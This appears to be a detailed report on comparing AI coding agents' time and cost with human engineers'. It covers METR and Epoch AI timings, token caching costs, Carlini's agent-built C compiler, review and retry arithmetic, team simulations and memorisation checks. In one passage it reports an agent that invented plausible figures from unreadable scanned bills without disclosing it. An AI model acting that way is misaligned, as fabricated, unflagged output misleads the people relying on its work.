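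This problem affects the trend less, as long as the models are wrong by about the same factor throughout. The starting figure of 2% is uncertain because it represents only two of the 101 working days in that quarter's data. The share was about 1% in each of the next two quarters, which each had several hundred days of data, and then rose to 5% in early 2026.

Epoch AI tested whether the models would change their estimates under better conditions. On 20 randomly chosen changes, letting them reason for longer moved the median estimate by about 10%. Then also giving them the complete code and tools for reading files made no difference to the typical estimate. These tests show that the estimates are stable, but not whether they are correct, because no one knows how long the 20 changes would have taken without AI.

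We can't apply METR's factor of 2 to 3 to Epoch AI's estimates, because METR's models were given the full record of each session, including the wrong turns, while Epoch AI's models were given mainly the finished change. Epoch AI also says that METR's validation doesn't transfer directly to its numbers.

The Codex hours are also hard to compare with METR's timings because Epoch AI's models estimated the time for an engineer who already knew the code, while METR timed people who didn't. An hour in the Codex study could therefore correspond to many hours in METR's trials, even if both figures were accurate.

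### Engineers who no longer work without AI

All three kinds of human figure depend on knowing how long the work takes without AI, which is becoming harder to measure. In an update on its productivity trials, METR (2026) reports that significantly more developers are declining to take part because they don't want to work without AI. In METR's survey, 30% to 50% of developers said they were keeping some tasks out of the study for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which it thinks affected who signed up.

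The engineers who still agree to work without AI, and the tasks they are willing to do that way, may not be typical. Engineers who normally use AI may also be out of practice at working without it. Suppose a task took engineers 8 hours in 2024 and takes similar engineers 12 hours today for this reason. An agent that solves it would appear to have done 12 hours of human work instead of 8, although neither the task nor the agent had changed.

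Timings from before this shift are still valid for the tasks they cover, but most of those tasks are too short to test current agents, and new tasks need new timings. Researchers could hire competitive programmers, who still practise without AI, but contest problems are short and have little in common with professional projects.

Even measuring how long assisted work takes has become harder. METR considers its time records unreliable for developers who run several agents at once, because a person may give instructions for one task while agents work on two others.

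"Cyborg evals", proposed in 2026, would not require measuring how long people take without AI. Researchers would give the same task to people using the current model and people using its successor, then measure the difference. They could also compare the newer model working alone with people using the older one, to see how much human help still adds. Under the proposal, researchers would preferably use tasks with a wide range of possible scores, because a pass-or-fail task no longer shows differences once everyone passes.

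METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this kind. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script (one that further trains an AI model) as much as possible. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

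The design solves the recruitment problem, since nobody has to give up AI. But it can't produce a figure like the 2 to 17 weeks, because no participant works without AI. Researchers could try to estimate an unassisted time by starting from an old study that included people without AI and multiplying the speed-ups of successive models, but the errors would multiply too. If each of five comparisons were 20% too high, the final figure would be about 2.5 times the true one. The tasks would also have to change as the models improved.

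### What a report should disclose

To interpret how long a person took on a task, readers need to know the person's skill and experience, whether they already knew the code, and which AI tools they could use. Familiarity with the code matters most in the evidence so far. It changed the time by a factor of 5 to 18 in METR's trial.

The report should also explain how people were paid, because payment can raise or lower the time estimate. METR's bonuses for speed encouraged contractors to work fast and possibly to drop tasks that were going badly. Its payments to task designers and their testers rose with the hours reported, which gave them an incentive to report more hours.

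Finally, the report should give the number of failed attempts and the time limit, because an average of five hours has a different meaning if nine out of ten people gave up than if everyone finished. If the time is an estimate, the report should include who made it, what they looked at and whether anyone has compared their earlier estimates with measured times.

| | HCAST timings | Gotree range | Codex estimates |
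|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Timed attempts for 76 tasks, estimates for 21 | Epoch AI's judgment | Middle of three models' estimates |
| Whose time | Professionals with about five years' experience on average | "A human engineer" | One experienced engineer, working alone |
| Familiar with the code | No | Not stated on the MirrorCode page | Yes |
| Pay | Bonuses for success and speed | No timed attempts | No timed attempts |
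| Attempts left out | About 174 of 460 | No timed attempts | No timed attempts |
| Known spread or error | Roughly a factor of 2.3 between people | Ends of the range differ by a factor of 8.5 | Highest estimate typically 2.5 times the lowest |

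## Counting what the agent's attempt takes and costs

Measuring an agent's time and cost involves less guesswork than measuring a human's, because the scaffold can log every request to the model and the provider charges a known price for each token. But the 14 hours and $251 for gotree still depend on prices, server speed and the limits Epoch AI set, and the $251 is only part of what someone would spend to get a working program from an agent.

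### How tokens turn into a bill

At every step, the scaffold sends the model the history of the run so far, including the instructions, the commands and their results. The provider charges for this history as input and for the model's response as output, and output costs more per token. Most of the history is unchanged from the previous step, so the provider can cache a processed copy and charge much less for reusing it.

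Anthropic's bills have four separate prices, according to *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026): for fresh input, output, writing text to the cache and reading it back. Two runs with the same number of tokens can therefore cost very different amounts. *Context Has a Price* (2026) uses a simpler calculation that leaves out the charge for writing to the cache:

cost = *P* × (*U* + *cC* + *pO*)

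Here *P* is the price of a fresh input token. *U*, *C* and *O* are the total numbers of fresh input, cached input and output tokens across all requests. The factors *c* and *p* are the prices of a cached input token and an output token, each divided by *P*.

*Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its most capable generally available model, lists prices of $8 per million fresh input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million cached tokens. Relative to the fresh input price, the cached price is *c* = 0.025 and the output price is *p* = 5.

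Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and documentation. At each step it writes 500 tokens and gets back 500 tokens of results, so the history grows by 1,000 tokens per step.

| | 200 steps | 400 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 219,000 tokens, $1.75 | 419,000 tokens, $3.35 |
| Cached input | 23.7 million tokens, $4.74 | 87.4 million tokens, $17.48 |
| Output | 100,000 tokens, $4.00 | 200,000 tokens, $8.00 |
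| Total | $10.49 | $28.83 |

Doubling the number of steps nearly triples the cost. The agent writes twice as much but rereads almost four times as much, because it takes twice as many steps and the history it rereads at each step is, on average, nearly twice as long. Without a cache, the shorter run would cost about $195.

The charge for writing to the cache makes little difference here. For the previous generation of models, Anthropic's listed price for storing text for five minutes was 1.25 times the input price. At that ratio, the shorter run would cost another 44 cents.

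Records of real use show the same pattern. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) analyses two collections of agent runs. As the histories grew longer, reading from the cache rose from 13% to 53% of the cost in one collection and from 30% to 73% in the other. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) reports that at one company that used Claude Opus for coding, the average request contained about 480,000 input tokens. The model read about 760 tokens for every token it wrote. The cache supplied 99.3% of the input, which cut the bill by 88.6%.

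The cost of a run therefore depends heavily on the size of the cache discount. Fable 5.2's cached tokens cost 2.5% of the fresh price, while *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* gives 5% to 10% for the models it covers. At 10%, the 200-step run would cost $24.70 instead of $10.49 for the same work.

Shortening the history to save money can instead raise the cost. When a scaffold edits the history, the provider has to process everything after the edit again at a higher price. The agent may also need what the scaffold removed. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool results raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra steps to work out what was missing and read it again.

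### What determines the elapsed time

The model's speed depends partly on what the customer pays. Fable 5.2 generates text up to 30% faster than its predecessor, according to Franzen (2026) in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic also sells a fast mode that is up to 2.5 times as fast and costs twice as much for input and output.

A faster model doesn't shorten the time an agent spends waiting for its commands to finish. If the model had worked for 10 of gotree's 14 hours and tests had run for the other four, a model 2.5 times as fast would have cut the total to eight hours, not the 5.6 hours you get by dividing all 14 by 2.5.

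Agents can also waste time on tests. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an early 2026 Anthropic project in which agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into processor instructions. Left alone, the agents would spend hours running tests instead of making progress. Carlini added an option that ran only 1% or 10% of the tests, with a different random sample for each agent so that together the agents still covered all of them.

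Long waits can also raise the bill, because the cache expires. If an agent with a history of 200,000 tokens runs a test for longer than the cache lasts, the provider has to process the history again. At Fable 5.2's prices, that costs $1.60, compared with 4 cents to read the history from the cache.

**Parallel agents** can shorten a project if the work divides into independent tasks. Carlini ran 16 agents on a shared copy of the code. Each agent claimed a task by creating a text file, so that no other agent would start it. This worked while there were many unrelated failing tests. But when the agents tried to compile the core of the Linux operating system, they all hit the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's changes, so 16 agents were no faster than one.

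Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler. A new test program compiled most of Linux with GCC and a random selection of files with the agents' compiler. If the result failed to run, the fault had to involve those files, and each agent could look for bugs in a different selection.

An hour of agent time is also ambiguous when agents work in parallel. The compiler took two weeks and cost just under $20,000, or about $60 per hour of elapsed time. If all 16 agents ran without a break, each cost less than $4 an hour.

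MirrorCode's two best-known runs also differ in cost per hour. The 19-day run cost $2,600, or about $5.70 an hour, while the gotree run cost about $18 an hour. Epoch AI's MirrorCode page doesn't name the model used in the longer run or explain the difference. The agent may have spent more of its time waiting for commands to finish, the servers may have been slower, or the model may have been cheaper.

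An attempt's total cost and total time are more useful than these hourly rates. The rates look like wages, but slower servers would lower them without changing the total cost.

An agent on slow servers could also reach the leaderboard's seven-day limit before finishing a task that it would complete on fast ones.

### How budgets shape results

Low budgets keep the cost of a full evaluation down. A model's entry on the MirrorCode leaderboard takes 90 attempts, three for each of 30 tasks. These would cost $900 in total at $10 each, about $22,600 at gotree's $251 each, and $234,000 if each cost as much as the 19-day run. Epoch AI notes that runs on benchmarks with low budgets last minutes or, at most, hours.

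MirrorCode limits tokens instead of dollars. The limit is 1 billion tokens per attempt in most of the paper's runs and 10 billion on the leaderboard. If these limits count cached tokens, and an agent uses the same mix of tokens as in the 200-step example, 1 billion tokens would cost about $440 at Fable 5.2's prices and 10 billion about $4,400. If all 1 billion were output tokens, they would cost $40,000. Two agents with the same token limit can therefore spend very different amounts.

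The larger budget let agents attempt work that a $10 limit would rule out, such as gotree, but no run was even near-perfect on four of the 25 programs. Epoch AI's page gives no score for the 19-day run. The Decoder reports that no model solved any large task, so if that run's target was in the large group, it must have fallen short of the full standard.

On shorter tasks, higher spending often goes with worse results. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* summarises several studies of coding agents in which accuracy peaked at a moderate cost and failed attempts cost more than successful ones. The agents used the extra tokens to view the same files repeatedly, retry, and keep working after they already had a passing solution. The failures may be causing the high costs, since an agent that is stuck keeps spending, so lower limits would not necessarily improve the results.

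A better test is how much each agent achieves within different budgets. In *Matching Matters*, Chi, Qi and colleagues (2026) compared seven models in four scaffolds on 30 command-line tasks and scored each result from 0 to 1. For each level of difficulty, they chose a range of budgets, counted a result as zero whenever its cost exceeded the budget, and averaged the scores over the range.

In Anthropic's scaffold, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.588 when cost didn't matter, compared with 0.488 for MiniMax-M2.5, a much cheaper model. With the budgets applied, Sonnet scored 0.113 and MiniMax 0.386. A benchmark's dollar limit could therefore determine which of the two models ranks higher. However, the researchers applied the budgets after the runs, and an agent that knew its budget from the start might have spent less.

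Their results also show how much the scaffold affects the cost. Gemini 3.5 Flash cost about $2 per success in each of three scaffolds and $12.00 in Anthropic's. It solved 12 tasks there, compared with 18 in OpenAI's Codex. Sonnet 4.6, however, had its lowest cost per success in Anthropic's scaffold, at $0.73, and its highest in Qwen's, at $2.48.

A high bill is weak evidence that a task was difficult. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* reports that token use depends on the model, the scaffold and the programming language, and only weakly on how difficult experts consider the task.

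### How prices are changing

The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5 on the same MirrorCode tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as Claude Opus 4.1. Price per token alone can't explain these changes, because the cost also depends on how many tokens a model uses.

To measure how much the cost of a given level of performance is falling, Epoch AI finds the cheapest model that reaches a certain benchmark score at each point in time (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). The cost fell by an average of 47% per quarter, or to about a thirteenth of its starting level in a year. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of advanced science questions for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

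The fall is fastest when a performance level is new, at 66% per quarter, and slows to 32% after two years. If these rates applied to gotree, a rebuild that cost $251 in June 2026 would cost between $29 and $116 by December. But the five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games, not software. Answering a science question also involves much less rereading than a 14-hour coding run, so the cost of long agent runs may be falling at a different rate.

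*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much less favourable trend for buyers. List prices for the same models fell by roughly 10% a year over 2025 and 2026. Adjusted for the quality of the models on sale, the fall was about 52% a year. But the price of a completed task stopped falling, because models that reason at length before answering used more tokens, which outweighed the lower price per token.

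The findings are compatible if buyers spend the savings on more capable models. Roodman and Bye look for the cheapest way to reach a fixed level of performance, while a customer who moves to each new reasoning model may get better work for the same money. Zhu's adjusted figure is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Excluding those with signs of contamination hardly changed the ranking of models, but it shifted the yearly price trend by two thirds of the measured fall.

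List prices are only a rough guide to what a customer pays. On Anthropic's rate card for the previous generation, batch processing was half price, and keeping the work in the United States cost 10% more. A company can also run an open model on its own machines and pay for hardware and electricity instead of tokens, as the company in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* did with GLM.

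A list price also doesn't show what the provider spends, because the provider may be making a profit or selling below cost to attract customers. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, a reader argues that investors' money subsidises AI prices, so part of the measured fall may not come from better technology. The list price is still the right starting point for someone buying an agent's work today, but anyone forecasting what the work will cost in five years needs to consider whether the provider can afford to keep charging that price.

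### What the bill for the C compiler leaves out

Carlini's compiler is a useful example because the account of it describes the human work as well as the agents' output. The agents wrote the compiler in the programming language Rust, and it translates programs written in C, a language used for much basic software. Carlini works at Anthropic and was testing the company's own model.

Over nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents used 2 billion input tokens and 140 million output tokens to produce about 100,000 lines of code. The average session cost about $10. The project got much further than one session could because each new agent continued from the shared code and the notes earlier agents left.

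The compiler can build a working version of Linux for three families of processors, though it needs help from GCC for one of them. It can also compile large programs such as FFmpeg, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. The agents had no internet access and used only Rust's standard library.

The $20,000 does not include **preparation and supervision**. Carlini found good collections of compiler tests, wrote programs to check the results, and wrote scripts for building open-source software with the new compiler. The tests also had to suit the agents, so they printed only a few lines at a time to avoid filling the history with useless text, and they put each error on one line where an agent could search for it.

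Carlini continued this work during the project, watching for mistakes and writing new tests to catch them. Near the end, the agents often broke existing features when they added new ones, so Carlini set up automatic checks to stop them from submitting such changes. No one had to approve each step, but a person still guided the agents by writing the tests.

Carlini says most of the effort went into this environment, but doesn't say how many hours it took. At the $150 an hour that METR once paid experienced developers, two 40-hour weeks of work would add $12,000. For a company that already has thorough tests, the added cost could be much lower.

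The gotree bill also leaves out the work of choosing the program, assembling its 2,001 tests and setting up the scaffold, which someone at Epoch AI or METR had to do. Epoch AI can reuse that work for every model it tests, but a company that wants one program rebuilt once would have to charge all of it to that program.

The reported costs also exclude earlier attempts. Carlini had given the same project to every model in the Claude 4 series. The first models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test collections but couldn't compile any large real project. The $20,000 covers only the attempt with Opus 4.6. The $251 for gotree likewise covers one run and excludes any spending by Epoch AI on failed runs.

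The agents also relied on GCC, a compiler that people have developed over decades. GCC helped them find the bugs in the Linux build, and their compiler still needs it to build Linux for ordinary PC processors. Starting Linux on these machines requires a small piece of 16-bit code that must fit in 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it uses GCC to compile this code instead. Carlini's demonstration also used GCC's assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, because the agents' own versions still had bugs.

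Carlini writes that the total is "a fraction of what it would cost me to produce this myself". That is probably true of a compiler with the same faults, but an expert would have produced something better. The agents' compiler can't yet replace an ordinary one, because it fails on some projects. Even with all its optimisations on, it produces less efficient programs than GCC does with none. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults with Opus 4.6 but mostly failed, because new features and repairs kept breaking existing features. A larger budget for the same model would therefore probably not have produced a compiler as good as an expert's.

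## Working out the ratio

The ratio is one side's time or cost divided by the other's. With the gotree figures, it ranges from below 1 to about 270, depending on which hours are counted and how much checking the agent's program needs.

### Gotree in hours and dollars

Epoch AI's estimate of 2 to 17 weeks for gotree is 80 to 680 working hours at 40 hours a week, or about 6 to 49 times the agent's 14 hours. In calendar time, it is 336 to 2,856 hours, or 24 to 204 times the agent's time.

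The working-hours ratio is harder to use because it divides a person's working hours by a machine's running time, and users don't pay for Opus 4.7 by the hour.

The cost ratio also depends on the engineer's hourly cost, assumed here to be $100. That comes to $208,000 for a year of 2,080 hours, which is between the $150,000 and $250,000 that *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (Herbold, 2026) uses for mid-level and senior developers, including the employer's overheads. At this rate, the engineer's rebuild would cost $8,000 to $68,000, or 32 to 271 times the agent's $251.

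All of that spread comes from the estimate of the human time. Replacing the range with a single middle value doesn't settle the ratio, because the result depends on which average is used. The ordinary average of 2 and 17 weeks is 9.5 weeks, which gives a cost ratio of 151. The geometric mean, which suits a range this wide better, is 5.8 weeks and gives a ratio of 93.

The agent's side varies too. Across the $100 to $400 that other successful rebuilds cost, the ratio runs from 20 to 680.

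### Adding an engineer's review

The $251 doesn't include the cost of having an engineer review the agent's program before anyone relies on it. If the review takes two days, which is an assumption like the pay rate, it adds $1,600. That brings the agent's total to $1,851 and cuts the cost ratio to between about 4 and 37.

The review now makes up 86% of the agent's cost, so cheaper tokens would hardly change the ratio. Halving the token price would raise the lower end only from 4.3 to 4.6.

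The pay rate also matters much less with a review included, because it then affects the cost of the review as well as the cost of the engineer's work. Kwa and colleagues used $143.61 an hour in their cost comparison. At that rate, the ratio without a review would rise from 32–271 to 46–389, but the ratio with a review would barely move, from 4.3–37 to 4.5–38. However high the rate, the ratio with a review could not exceed 5 at the lower end or 42.5 at the upper end, which are the engineer's 80 and 680 hours divided by the 16 hours of review.

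Review also takes calendar time. If the agent works overnight and the engineer reviews the program over the next two days, the whole job takes about 48 hours. The calendar ratio falls from 24–204 to about 7–60.

Two days is not enough to read the whole program carefully. Herbold cites a code review study in which reviewers needed 60 to 90 minutes for 200 to 400 lines and found 70% to 90% of the defects. At that pace, 16,000 lines would take 40 to 120 hours, though the agent's version may be shorter than the original. A two-day review would have to rely on tests, trial use and a close reading of selected parts.

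| Review at $100 an hour | Agent's total | Cost ratio if only the agent's program gets the review | Cost ratio if the engineer's program gets it too |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $251 | 32–271 | 32–271 |
| 16 hours | $1,851 | 4.3–37 | 5.2–38 |
| 40 hours | $4,251 | 1.9–16 | 2.8–17 |
| 120 hours | $12,251 | 0.7–5.6 | 1.6–6.5 |

In the last row, the agent costs more than an engineer who takes two weeks and whose work nobody reviews. Many companies review everyone's code, so the right-hand column is often the fairer comparison. If a company reads an agent's program more closely than a trusted colleague's, the true ratio lies between the two columns.

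In *Beyond Code Generation*, a synthesis of evidence on coding agents, Bhati (2026) calls such costs a "verification tax". The term covers automatic tests, reviewers' time, security analysis, rework and failures that reach users. Bhati reports that developers at Google spend about 60 minutes getting an average change through review.

### When the agent fails

So far the arithmetic assumes that the agent succeeds on its first attempt. Let *c* be the cost of an attempt, *v* the cost of checking it and *p* the probability that it succeeds. Suppose the company keeps trying until the agent succeeds. It pays *c* + *v* for the first attempt, and with probability 1 − *p* it is back where it started. The average total *E* therefore satisfies

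*E* = (*c* + *v*) + (1 − *p*)*E*

which gives

*E* = (*c* + *v*) / *p*

Nobody has published a success rate for repeated attempts at gotree, and under MirrorCode's strict rule no attempt has succeeded. This example therefore uses the 56% that Epoch AI reports for Opus 4.7 across the whole benchmark as the success rate. With the two-day review included, the average cost per success is $1,851 / 0.56, or about $3,305, and the cost ratio falls to between 2.4 and 21.

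If a company has automatic tests that reject every failed attempt at almost no cost, the engineer has to review only the successful one. The average cost is then *c*/*p* + *v*, or $448 + $1,600 = $2,048, and the ratio rises to between 3.9 and 33.

**Handing the task to a person.** A company may prefer to try the agent once and give the task to an engineer if it fails. If the engineer costs *H*, this plan costs *c* + *v* + (1 − *p*)*H* on average. It is cheaper than starting with the engineer when

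*p* > (*c* + *v*) / *H*

For gotree with a two-day review, the agent needs more than a 23% chance of success if the engineer would cost $8,000, and more than a 2.7% chance if the engineer would cost $68,000. So a large job can be worth giving to an agent that will probably fail.

The savings are much smaller than the headline ratio suggests. If the agent succeeds 56% of the time, trying it first costs $5,371 on average when an engineer costs $8,000, a ratio of 1.5, and $31,771 when an engineer costs $68,000, a ratio of 2.1. Even if the agent and the review were free, the company would still pay the engineer 44% of the time, so the ratio could never exceed 1/0.44, or about 2.3.

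An agent must succeed more often on shorter tasks to be worth using. In the trial on METR's own code, one issue took a maintainer 5 minutes to fix and another took 20. Maintainers needed an average of 3.5 minutes to judge an agent's solution. If the model were free and checking took that average time, the agent would have to succeed more than 70% of the time on the five-minute issue and more than 17.5% of the time on the 20-minute one. The 70% figure is probably too high, because easier issues were generally quicker to judge. OpenAI's o1 averaged 0.875 out of 1 on the shorter issue and scored zero on all five attempts at the longer one.

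The retry formula assumes that attempts are independent, meaning that a failure doesn't change the chance of success next time. Results from the METR trial suggest otherwise, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet got full marks on all five attempts at one issue and zero on all 26 attempts at four others. Another attempt at those four would probably have wasted money, whatever the model's average score.

Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on half of a company's tasks and 22% of the time on the other half. Its average success rate is 56%, but a task it has just failed is probably one of the hard ones, so its chance of succeeding on the next attempt is only about 30%. At gotree's prices, retrying every task until the agent succeeds would cost an average of $5,235 per task, compared with the $3,305 that the formula gives for a uniform 56%. If the agent could never do some of the tasks, the retries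 would never end.

A company should therefore update *p* after every failure and apply the handover rule again. Bhati also asks when another attempt stops being worth its cost. That depends on the chance of success on this particular task after the failures so far, which a benchmark average doesn't measure. Repeated runs of each task help more. Epoch AI allows three attempts at each MirrorCode leaderboard task. That is enough to show whether failures cluster on the same tasks, but not enough to measure the success rate on any one task.

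A check that misses errors can make an agent look cheaper, because the company stops paying for attempts once it accepts a faulty program. If a share *q* of failed attempts pass the check, the chance of accepting an attempt is *a* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*q*, and the average cost until acceptance is (*c* + *v*)/*a*.

In the study Herbold cites, reviewers missed 10% to 30% of defects. If *q* is 20%, the middle of that range, the company accepts 64.8% of attempts. Its average cost falls from $3,305 to $2,856, but 14% of the programs it accepts are faulty.

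A full calculation adds the damage those programs cause. Herbold uses $25,000 for a major bug in a simple web application and $300,000 in a large company's system. If every faulty program led to one such bug, the average cost would be about $6,250 in the first case and $43,600 in the second. An engineer who charged $8,000 and made no such mistake would be much cheaper in the second case. Engineers make mistakes too, so a fair comparison also adds the damage from theirs. A rare error in a gotree date command would presumably cost far less than either figure.

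### Studies that observed both sides

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues at METR made an early comparison of what AI agents cost to run and what people are paid. They divided the average salary of a mid-level engineer at Google by 2,000 hours to get an hourly rate of $143.61. More than 80% of the agents' successful runs cost less than 10% of what a person would have earned for the same task.

Kwa and colleagues used this result to argue that evaluators could spend much more on each run and remain competitive with people. The result supports that argument well, but it doesn't show what the work would cost a customer, because it omits failed runs and checking. If a run costs 10% of a person's pay and succeeds half the time, each success costs 20% of that pay, plus the cost of checking. They recognised this and planned a measure that would combine the model's cost, its success rate and the time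 needed to judge its work.

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, October 2025), a study from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, made a broader comparison of people and agents on 16 office tasks. The researchers recorded what each did on the computer. Only four of the tasks were software engineering. The others included analysing data, matching invoices, writing a job description and designing a logo.

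The researchers hired three people for each task through Upwork, a website for freelancers, and let them use any software they liked. About a quarter of the recorded human attempts involved AI tools, so the human figures don't show how long the work takes without AI. The agents were ChatGPT Agent, Manus and two versions of OpenHands, an open-source scaffold, one running GPT-4o and the other Claude Sonnet 4. All of these models are now old.

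On tasks that both a person and an agent completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time, which makes them about 8.5 times as fast. People charged an average of $24.79 per task. OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4, so people cost about 26 and 10 times as much, respectively. These costs are averages over all the tasks, including those the agents failed.

The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than people's, and some of their failures looked like finished work. One agent couldn't read a set of scanned bills, so it invented plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet without mentioning the problem.

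Wang and colleagues were right to compare times only on tasks that both the agents and the professionals completed successfully, because counting the short times of agents that give up early would make agents look faster than they are. The restriction made little difference here, since the agents took 88.6% less time across all tasks.

But restricting the sample to tasks that both agents and people completed also overstates the agents' advantage, because it selects the tasks that suit them and leaves out the time someone must spend finishing the rest. Suppose ten tasks each take a person 60 minutes and an agent 7 minutes, and the agent succeeds on five. On those five, it saves 88% of the time. A company that needs all ten done would use 70 minutes of agent time and then 300 minutes of a person's time, instead of 600 minutes of a person's time. That saves 38%, and time spent checking the agent's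 work would reduce the saving further.

The 88.6% figure doesn't solve this problem, because it includes the time an agent spent failing but not the time a person would then need to do the task.

Checking affects the cost figures even more because the tasks were so cheap. At $100 an hour, 15 minutes of checking costs $25, slightly more than the average freelancer charged for the whole task. Wang and colleagues also found that people who had AI do an entire task were 17.7% slower than those who worked without it, partly because they spent time checking and correcting its output. They may also have been less skilled to begin with.

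The researchers also tried dividing the work between a person and an agent. Manus had failed a data analysis task because it got stuck looking for the files. When a person collected the files first, the agent finished the analysis correctly, and the job took 68.7% less time than a person working alone. That is about three times as fast, compared with 8.5 times as fast on tasks that both agents and people completed successfully, but it covers a complete job with a correct result.

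### The cost of a mixed team

A company that uses agents every day also has to pay people to supervise them. Herbold's paper, published in October 2026, describes a computer simulation of software teams that includes this cost. Each simulated project lasts two years and receives new features to build every week. The developers first spend their hours talking with colleagues, then monitoring agents, reviewing their design proposals and solving problems they hand back, and write code only in the time left over.

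Both people and agents introduce bugs. Tests, code reviews and security audits catch some of them, and the rest reach users. Herbold adds up the costs of developers, tokens and the bugs that reach users, and divides the total by the number of features delivered. He then uses an automated search to look for the cheapest team in each of 432 scenarios, which differ in the skill of the developers and agents, the speed of the project, the cost of bugs and the effects of untidy code.

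Teams with agents were cheaper in 71.6% of the scenarios, excluding the fastest projects, which no human-only team could keep up with. The median human-only team cost 1.93 times as much as the corresponding mixed team.

This ratio is far lower than one based on token prices alone. In the simulation, a mid-level developer takes two hours to build a feature, at a salary cost of $144. An agent builds one for between $2.28 and $7.60 at current prices. Herbold also included a pessimistic case that combines the weakest agent's abilities with ten times the strongest agent's price.

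| Agent in the simulation | Tokens per feature | Developer's pay per feature ÷ token cost | Median human-only cost ÷ mixed-team cost | Scenarios where the mixed team is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | $2.28 | 63 | 1.11 | 55.6% |
| Medium | $3.80 | 38 | 3.35 | 87.7% |
| Strongest | $7.60 | 19 | 6.13 | 98.8% |
| Pessimistic case | $76.00 | 1.9 | 0.93 | 44.4% |

At current prices, the ranking of the three agents by ratio of pay to tokens reverses when the ratio is calculated for the whole team. The weakest agent goes from best to worst because it introduces about 0.20 bugs per feature, compared with 0.03 for the strongest. A team using it has to spend more on finding bugs and still misses more of them. In the cheapest teams, an average of 61% of the agent budget went to finding bugs, and developers cost more than agents in 65% of those teams.

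The median ratio also rose with the number of features a project received each week, from 1.12 at three features to 1.74 at 12 and 8.65 at 75. When features arrive slowly, a small human team can already do most of the work, so agents can save less.

These results depend heavily on what Herbold assumes about bugs. In the simulation, 44% of bugs are major, and each one that reaches users costs at least $25,000. A mid-level developer introduces 0.12 bugs per feature. So before any checking, a feature that costs $144 to write would have about $1,320 in expected damage from major bugs, even in a simple web application. If real bugs usually cost much less, weak agents would compare better with human-only teams than they do here.

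Other assumptions favour the agents. Herbold sets their bug rates from scores on SWE-bench Verified, which probably overstate how well the agents do on real code, and assumes each agent needs only 2.5 hours of monitoring a week. The simulation also gives a second inspection the same chance of catching a bug as the first, although Herbold notes that a reviewer who has missed a bug once is likely to miss it again. The same independence assumption makes the retry formula too optimistic. Herbold calls for testing the simulation against real projects, especially its figures for how many bugs agents catch and what the missed ones cost.

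## Checking what a passing test score proves

A program that passes its tests may not be equal to one that an engineer would deliver, although the cost ratios for gotree are calculated as if it were. The model may have memorised the original code, or the new program may work only on inputs like the ones in the tests. The program may also work well but be so badly organised that no team would want to maintain it.

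### Models may remember the original program

MirrorCode and ProgramBench use open-source programs, so an agent may be able to reproduce parts of the code from memory. It would not have this advantage when replacing a company's private software.

Agents succeeded on programs that showed no signs of memorisation in Epoch AI's screen and failed on some that did. This weakens the suspicion that they passed by remembering the programs, but doesn't remove it, because the screen can only find the kind of memory it tests for. A model that can't recite a function on request may still remember how the program divides up its work or which unusual cases it handles. Models are also more likely to have memorised famous programs, which tend to be large, so agents may fail on them because of their size even if memory helps. A fairer comparison would match programs by size and number of tests, but 25 programs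 are too few for that.

Some of what a model learned in training is fair to use. An engineer rebuilding gotree would know the standard file formats for evolutionary trees or look them up, so a model that has learned them saves only the lookup time.

Epoch AI keeps three of the programs private, so developers can't easily train models on those tasks or on other people's solutions to them. If the three are open source like the rest, their original code may still be in the training data. Only two of them count towards the leaderboard, and they make up 12 of a model's 90 attempts. A model that had trained on the public tasks might do worse on those 12, but that is too few attempts to detect anything but a large difference.

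The leaderboard usually pairs Go, a common language, with Ada, a rare one, which gives another check. Gotree's developers wrote it in Go, so a model that had memorized the code could copy much of it into a Go version but would have to translate it for an Ada version.

In early August, Claude Fable 5 had solved 64% of MirrorCode and GPT-5.6 Sol 20%, according to the newsletter The Innermost Loop (*Welcome to August 4, 2026*, 2026). If these are leaderboard averages, half of the tasks are in the common language and half in the rare one. Fable 5 would then have solved at least 28% of the rare-language tasks, even if it solved every common-language task, so copying code word for word couldn't explain its whole score.

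The language comparison can't rule out looser forms of memorisation, because a model can translate code it has memorised into another language. A lower score in Ada wouldn't prove memorisation either, since models are trained on much less Ada than Go and may write it worse.

Yang and colleagues ran a related test on ProgramBench by forbidding agents to use the original program's language. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 did noticeably worse, all three OpenAI models improved by 4.2%, and the other four models scored about the same. If the scores had depended mainly on copying remembered code, all the models should have done worse. The rule also raised the use of Python from 36% of runs to 51%, and Yang and colleagues suggest that some models choose their language badly when given a free choice. Memorisation could explain the drop for the two Opus models, but so could a less suitable language.

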